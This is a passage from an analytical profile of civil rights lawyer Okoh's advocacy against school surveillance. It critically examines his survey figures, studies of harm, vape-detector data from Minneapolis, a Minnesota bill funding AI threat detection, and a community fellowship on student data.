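The large drop in crime prediction is probably due in part to a change in the survey question. In 2023 it covered predictions of crime, violence or self-harm, so a teacher whose school used suicide alerts could truthfully say yes. The 2024 version left out self-harm and covered the past school year rather than the present, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Okoh described the 2023 result as schools using analytics to find future criminals, and his slides labeled it "predictive policing". The 2024 figure of 20% is closer to what he meant.

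These are also percentages of teachers, but *Digital Pushout* presents them as percentages of schools. Teachers may not know what their district shares with the police, and a teacher who knows of a single case may answer yes. In their 2025 essay, Barabas and Okoh cited a survey of 3,000 teachers. If they meant CDT's 2023 survey, that figure is roughly the total number of teachers, parents and students surveyed.

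The survey's sample looks odd. Among teachers licensed in special education, 51% reported facial recognition and 57% reported data-sharing with police, compared with 18% and 21% of other teachers. These gaps are surprising because most special education teachers work in the same buildings as everyone else. The overall figures of 33% and 38% imply that nearly half the teachers surveyed held a special education license, a much larger share than in the profession as a whole. If special education teachers had made up 15% of the sample and answered the same way, the totals would have been about 23% for facial recognition and 26% each for data-sharing and crime prediction.

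Even the lower figures would mean the practice is common, so they don't undermine Okoh's argument. The survey also supports his point about poorer schools. In schools that receive Title I money, federal aid for schools with many low-income students, 48% of teachers reported data-sharing with police, twice the share at other schools. More recently, CDT wrote in an email about its 2025 report that almost one in five teachers said student data was going to immigration enforcement.

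Okoh backed up the survey with federal data on security cameras, though ordinary cameras don't use AI, and he reported a different increase each time. It was 30% since 2007–08 in the coalition's letter, and 70% "in recent years" in his testimony a week later. In *Dangerous Data* he wrote that 80.6% of schools had cameras in 2015 and 91.1% in 2019, a rise of about 13%. The 70% may be measured from 1999–2000, the first year in the table he cited.

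### The evidence of harm

Okoh relied most on a 2022 study by Odis Johnson and Jason Jabbari in the *Journal of Criminal Justice*, which compared schools by how much surveillance infrastructure they had. According to Okoh, the high-surveillance schools suspended more students, had lower math scores and sent fewer students to college, even after the researchers accounted for differences in school demographics. Anyangwe and Okoh reported that Black students bore the losses in test scores and college enrollment.

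This is better evidence than a survey of opinions because it deals with what happened to students. But schools don't install surveillance at random. A school with more fights may buy more cameras and also suspend more students, and adjusting for demographics would not remove that difference. The comparison therefore depends on how well the researchers matched schools that had similar problems beforehand. It also measured surveillance as a whole, so it can't show the effect of adding facial recognition or a risk score to a school that already has cameras and guards.

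His own earlier figures undermine another of his arguments. In *Dangerous Data*, Okoh suggested that surveillance could help explain why schools referred about 61,900 students to police in 2020–21, when most teaching was partly or wholly online. He and Anyangwe had earlier put referrals in 2017–18 at nearly 230,000. Referrals had therefore fallen by almost three quarters, as one would expect with school buildings closed.

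### A ban or tighter rules

Schools have a duty to supervise children, and some of the technology helps them do it without compiling files for the police. GovTech describes Iterate.ai software that looks for weapons, does not recognize faces and, according to the company, collects no personal information. Indiana planned to give every district a dashboard that flags students at risk of not graduating, after 84 districts reported that at least half their students were chronically absent. The NOTICE Coalition opposes such early warning systems, but schools need to know which students have stopped attending in order to help them. Education Week (2023) reported that 63% of both parents and students surveyed for 2021–22 thought the benefits of monitoring students online outweighed the risks, although support later fell.

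Okoh replied in *Dangerous Data* that there is "little to no evidence" that school surveillance technology improves safety. He pointed to Utica, New York, where the district gave up its automated weapons detectors after they performed badly. He is right that vendors should have to show their products work. But a lack of studies is not evidence that a product fails, and other detectors may perform better than Utica's.

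Okoh's better reply is about how the data is used later. In Pasco, the sheriff used the schools' early warning system to look for future criminals, and the sharing went on for years despite FERPA. That is a good reason to distrust rules that let schools keep such a system and rely on the district to bar the police from it.

A ban on buying facial recognition is in one respect easier to enforce than a ban on data-sharing, because the purchase requires a contract, equipment and a budget line that parents can find. Data-sharing requires only a login, so secrecy would make a ban on it ineffective, as it did FERPA in Pasco, unless someone outside the district checked for compliance.

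The scope of a ban is also unclear. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told Langreo that "police surveillance technologies" could be hard to define, and that no one has settled where supervising students ends and surveilling them begins. Okoh's definition of school surveillance in *Dangerous Data* includes ordinary security cameras, which nine in ten schools have. His proposals are narrower, but they differ from each other. The coalition's letter names facial recognition, social media surveillance and predictive policing as examples, while *Dangerous Data* adds drones and vape detectors and leaves social media surveillance out of its list for state bans.

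Facial recognition and predictive policing appear every time, and the case for banning them is the strongest. Both single out individual children, and their likely harm is easier to show than their benefit. The audits Okoh himself asked for seem a more sensible first step than a ban for weapons detectors and early warning systems, provided districts publish the results and keep the data away from the police.

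## Georgetown, TechTonic Justice and work with community organizers

Okoh joined the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy and Technology, a research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., as Senior Associate. He probably moved there from CLASP in the summer of 2024, since Georgetown Law created his staff page on 18 August that year.

That October the center and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) presented a training session on defending young clients. According to NACDL's *Watched Youth* (2024), Okoh and the law professor Kate Weisburd were the panelists, and the subjects included phone and social media searches, GPS ankle monitors and school surveillance. One client can face all of these, as when school software flags a student's message, police search the student's phone, and a judge orders an ankle monitor until trial. A lawyer who doesn't know how the software works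 will struggle to challenge the flag that started the case.

In December, Okoh told EdSurge that surveillance companies tend to make marketing pushes after school shootings, and that police never want to give up resources, even ones that don't help. He has also said that police are often the only well-funded service available, and these remarks suggest that vendors and departments have their own reasons to keep the equipment as well. He told EdSurge that he "came out of law school suing police departments", which is the clearest sign that his early work included litigation, though he named no case.

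EdSurge reports Okoh as citing a poll of teachers to show that surveillance programs had led police to contact more than 40% of students. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because teachers can't know this. The poll more likely found that 40% of teachers knew of at least one such student. In a 2025 CDT report (cited in The Emancipator's *Watched*, 2026), 25% of teachers knew of a student whom police or a school officer had contacted over online activity.

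EdSurge also interviewed Ruben Espinoza, police chief of the Santa Fe school district in Texas, which used facial recognition for four years after the 2018 shooting there. The system sent a few alerts, none connected with a major incident, and the district dropped it when it could no longer afford $1,800 per camera each year. Espinoza would still recommend it because no one can measure how many crimes it prevented, though that would also be the case if it had prevented none.

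In May 2025, Okoh told Word In Black that he knew of no school that had tested these tools for civil rights compliance before buying them (*Black Students Being Watched Under AI*, 2025). The article also reported his view that this failure violates federal funding laws. He is probably overstating the law, since Title VI prohibits discrimination and a school could comply without testing its software, though it would have little way of knowing whether it did.

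### Vape detectors in Minnesota

Okoh wrote the NOTICE Coalition's *Automating School Surveillance* (November 2024) with Ellie Spangler and Marika Pfefferkorn. The report focuses on vape detectors in Minnesota, though more than 1,500 districts across the country had bought them.

A vape detector hangs in a bathroom or locker room and samples the air. When its software classifies the readings as vapor, it alerts school staff and sometimes the school's police officer. The detector has no camera, so schools work out who was vaping from hallway cameras, which can record every student who leaves the bathroom after an alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Schools are using surveillance tech to catch students vaping* (2024). Vendors also sell add-ons such as speech recognition and "aggression" detection.

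An alert can lead to questioning, suspension, or a police citation and a hearing in a teen vaping court. The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from Minneapolis, which tried the detectors in two high schools and two middle schools. Keierleber (2025) analyzed the city's records in *Vaping Is 'Everywhere Now' in Schools* for The 74, an education news site. The detectors went live in September 2024. Over the previous two years, the four schools had averaged one vaping punishment per 3.1 school days, and over the next nine months they averaged one per 1.4 days. Nearly 81% of the incidents led to suspension, and only 7% to a referral to a drug and alcohol counselor.

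The schools received an average of 412 alerts a day, and about 580 alerts for every student they disciplined. The two high schools had 93% of the vape alerts, but the middle schools wrote up 53% of the cases. A student's chance of punishment seems to have depended heavily on whether staff had time to follow up. In one case, a middle school suspended a seventh grader and an eighth grader who denied vaping. According to the disciplinary record, they were in the bathroom when the alert came.

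Okoh and Pfefferkorn returned to the Minneapolis pilot with four other authors in *Unproven Vape Detection Tech Expands Surveillance in Schools, Threatening Privacy* (Whitney, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They found no public evidence that HALO, the brand of detector Minneapolis used, lastingly reduces vaping. They counted over 20,000 alerts in the 2024–25 school year, while Keierleber counted more than 45,000 in seven months of that year, and neither article explains the difference.

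Whitney and colleagues also warned that the detectors might produce false positives. Keierleber found some evidence against this, since few alerts came outside school hours. IPVM, a firm that tests surveillance equipment, found that the devices generally detect vapor, but that some alerts arrived more than 20 seconds late. By then the student who was vaping may have left and someone else may have walked in, so a school can punish the wrong student even when the detector has correctly detected vapor.

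Okoh and his co-authors reported that student vaping in Minnesota had risen only 3% since districts began buying detectors in 2016, while the number of students disciplined for tobacco had risen 121%. These statewide figures include schools without detectors, and they can't show how much of the increase the devices caused. The Minneapolis comparison is better evidence because it covers the same schools before and after, but it doesn't include similar schools without detectors.

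The authors recommended that schools:

- check vendors' claims, contracts and data terms before buying
- write policies on the technology's use together with parents
- put money into counseling, peer support and mental health services

They also wanted state consumer protection agencies to consider action against misleading marketing. A policy on use is milder than the ban Okoh sought at CLASP, since it assumes that some schools will keep the technology. The NOTICE Coalition has gone further and called on Minneapolis to give up its detectors.

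Not every student agrees. In the summer of 2025 the coalition brought dozens of young people to a college in St. Paul to discuss school surveillance. Nathan Wanna, a 14-year-old from the city, told The 74 that he wished his school had the detectors, because they might keep his friends from being tempted. That is a good reason, but it depends on the detectors deterring students. Alerts in Minneapolis did fall over time, though Keierleber could not tell whether students were vaping less or the schools had adjusted the detectors.

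### The move to TechTonic Justice

Okoh joined TechTonic Justice between May and October 2025. Word In Black still gave his Georgetown title in May, and in October he signed an article as TechTonic's Senior Attorney for Civil Rights and Technology. Georgetown Law still listed him in September 2026, but that page is probably out of date, because its last recorded edit was in May 2025 and his Tech Policy Press biography lists Georgetown as a former employer. He still used the Senior Attorney title in April 2026, but in July The Emancipator called him TechTonic's national director for civil rights and technology, so TechTonic may have promoted him in between.

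TechTonic Justice works nationwide from Los Angeles to help low-income people harmed by automated decision systems. It trains legal aid lawyers, who represent poor clients for free, to recognize and challenge these systems. It also supports their lawsuits and teaches community groups how the technology works.

TechTonic Justice's founder, Kevin De Liban, spent more than 12 years at Legal Aid of Arkansas. According to the organization's *Kevin De Liban*, he led a campaign that ended the state's use of algorithms that had cut the home care of elderly and disabled people. Such software converts an assessment of someone's needs into hours of care. If the hours are cut, an aide comes less often, and the person may have no one to help them out of bed. De Liban also helped stop Medicaid reporting rules under which 18,000 people had lost health insurance in five months. In another campaign, he overcame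 qualified immunity, the doctrine that usually protects officials from paying damages themselves.

The job widens Okoh's focus from schools to health care, housing and other public services. The harm is different too. Officials in Pasco County used records to decide whom to watch, while the state of Arkansas used them to decide how much help someone would get. In both cases, people may not know how to contest the decision.

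Since the move, Okoh's articles and testimony have still been about schools, but one recent subject is close to De Liban's. In early 2026 Minneapolis Public Schools asked companies for proposals to automate accommodation plans with AI. These plans set out the help that federal law requires schools to give students with disabilities. Okoh told The Emancipator that automating them would have weakened those students' education. He estimated that hundreds of districts were considering something similar, which may be right, but he gave no count.

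### Weapons detectors and a Minnesota bill

In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their weapons on a group of Black teenagers and handcuffed a 16-year-old after an AI system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Okoh and Pfefferkorn responded the following week in Baltimore Beat with *Baltimore County must protect Black children from dangerous AI*. They asked the county to hold hearings on an AI policy, train school staff, and publish its data on false alerts, police contacts and searches. They wrote that, in the policy, the county should prohibit high-risk uses of AI and consider compensation or other redress for people harmed.

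The request for data is the most useful of these, because you can't tell from one terrible mistake how often the system errs. Okoh and Pfefferkorn did cite an error rate from another case, the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 action against the detector company Evolv. They wrote that Evolv's system mistook ordinary school items for weapons at rates of up to 50%, "the accuracy of a coin flip". But "up to 50%" is the worst rate rather than the usual one, and false alarms on laptops don't show how often a detector misses a gun.

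They also repeated Okoh's unsupported claim that the Justice Department had found that Pasco's risk algorithm violated disability law. They added that a federal court had declared the program unconstitutional, but the Pasco lawsuit ended in a settlement that did not concern the student list.

In April 2026 the NOTICE Coalition and the Twin Cities Innovation Alliance (TCIA) opposed a Minnesota bill to fund threat detection in schools. *HF3753/SF3901 Funds AI Surveillance Technologies in Minnesota Schools* (2026) names Okoh and Pfefferkorn as its contacts, but the coalition signed it collectively. The bill would let schools in a pilot program use "predictive analytics and artificial intelligence-driven software". The coalition warned that the bill would be one of the largest state investments in predictive policing in US history, but did not say how much it would cost. Whether the software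 amounted to predictive policing would depend on what data schools gave it, since a program that looks for guns in camera footage is different from one that scores students on their discipline records.

The coalition cited a National Academies finding that schools disproportionately put Black students and students in special education through threat assessments, and that most of the threats are not serious. Software that sends more students into this process could widen the gap. The coalition acknowledged that almost no one has studied whether the detectors themselves flag some groups more often. This lack of research is a reason to demand testing, but it isn't evidence that the detectors are biased.

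FERPA lets schools share education records, which can include footage that directly concerns a student, with contractors who do work for the school under its direct control. This weakens the coalition's objection that vendors receive the footage without parental consent. The stronger objection is to how long a vendor keeps the footage, since one prospective vendor reportedly said its system could track certain students indefinitely.

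The coalition told lawmakers that no amendment could fix the bill, then listed questions about error rates and independent testing that a good vendor might be able to answer. It proposed a state ban on spending for high-risk surveillance, enforceable standards for AI in schools, and a study of how existing tools affect discipline and police contact. Okoh told The Emancipator that federal data doesn't meaningfully track the unequal effects of school surveillance, so a state study would fill a gap. The Emancipator reported that the Trump administration had weakened federal civil rights enforcement in education, which makes state action more important to the coalition than it was in 2024.

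### The No Data About Us Without Us Fellowship

TCIA designed No Data About Us Without Us to help parents in Minnesota respond to algorithms in public schools. The NOTICE Coalition and the Edgelands Institute then turned it into a national fellowship, which began in August 2024. It brought together eight organizers, artists and educators from Houston, the Twin Cities and Chicago. Okoh ran it with several others, including Chelsea Barabas, who, according to the NOTICE Coalition, researches how digital surveillance pushes students out of school.

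The fellows ran workshops, trained young people and did community research. They also used poetry, portraits and a puppet show about school surveillance to interest people who might not read a policy brief. *Seeds of Kinship* (Barabas and Okoh, 2025) describes the work of three fellows from the Houston area. Tammie Lang Campbell, who has defended families in school discipline cases for decades, held a Black History Month event on AI and student privacy. She favors "participatory defense", in which families learn together how a case works and step in to support one another. Chinelo Dike and Christianna Thomas, a high school student, looked at web filters that blocked mental health services and basic educational materials, and held workshops about them with other young people.

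In their October 2025 essay on the fellowship, Barabas and Okoh place this work in the tradition of Afrofuturism. The word usually refers to art, music and fiction that imagine Black futures, often with new technology, but they use it more practically, for the ways people facing racial oppression support each other and try out alternatives now. They also draw on "fugitivity", an idea from Black radical thought that they define as "the refusal to be confined by systems of domination". Students who study a web filter and decide for themselves what online safety should look like are doing roughly what they have in mind, which doesn't mean running away from schools or technology.

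Barabas and Okoh open the essay with a 14-year-old whom police in Texas arrested in class over a joke on social media. He had been in juvenile detention for three days by the time his family reached Campbell. Barabas and Okoh ask whom to call "when AI labels your child a criminal", but they don't identify any software that flagged the joke, and another student could have reported it. The case is weak evidence about AI, though it shows how harshly a school and the police can treat a joke.

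Barabas and Okoh's essays report no measured results from the fellowship, such as attendance figures or changes in school policy. No one could expect eight people to reduce arrests in a few months, but the organizers could have counted how many parents came to a workshop and later asked to see their child's records. Barabas and Okoh call this kind of work fragile because philanthropic money is scarce, and such figures might help raise more.
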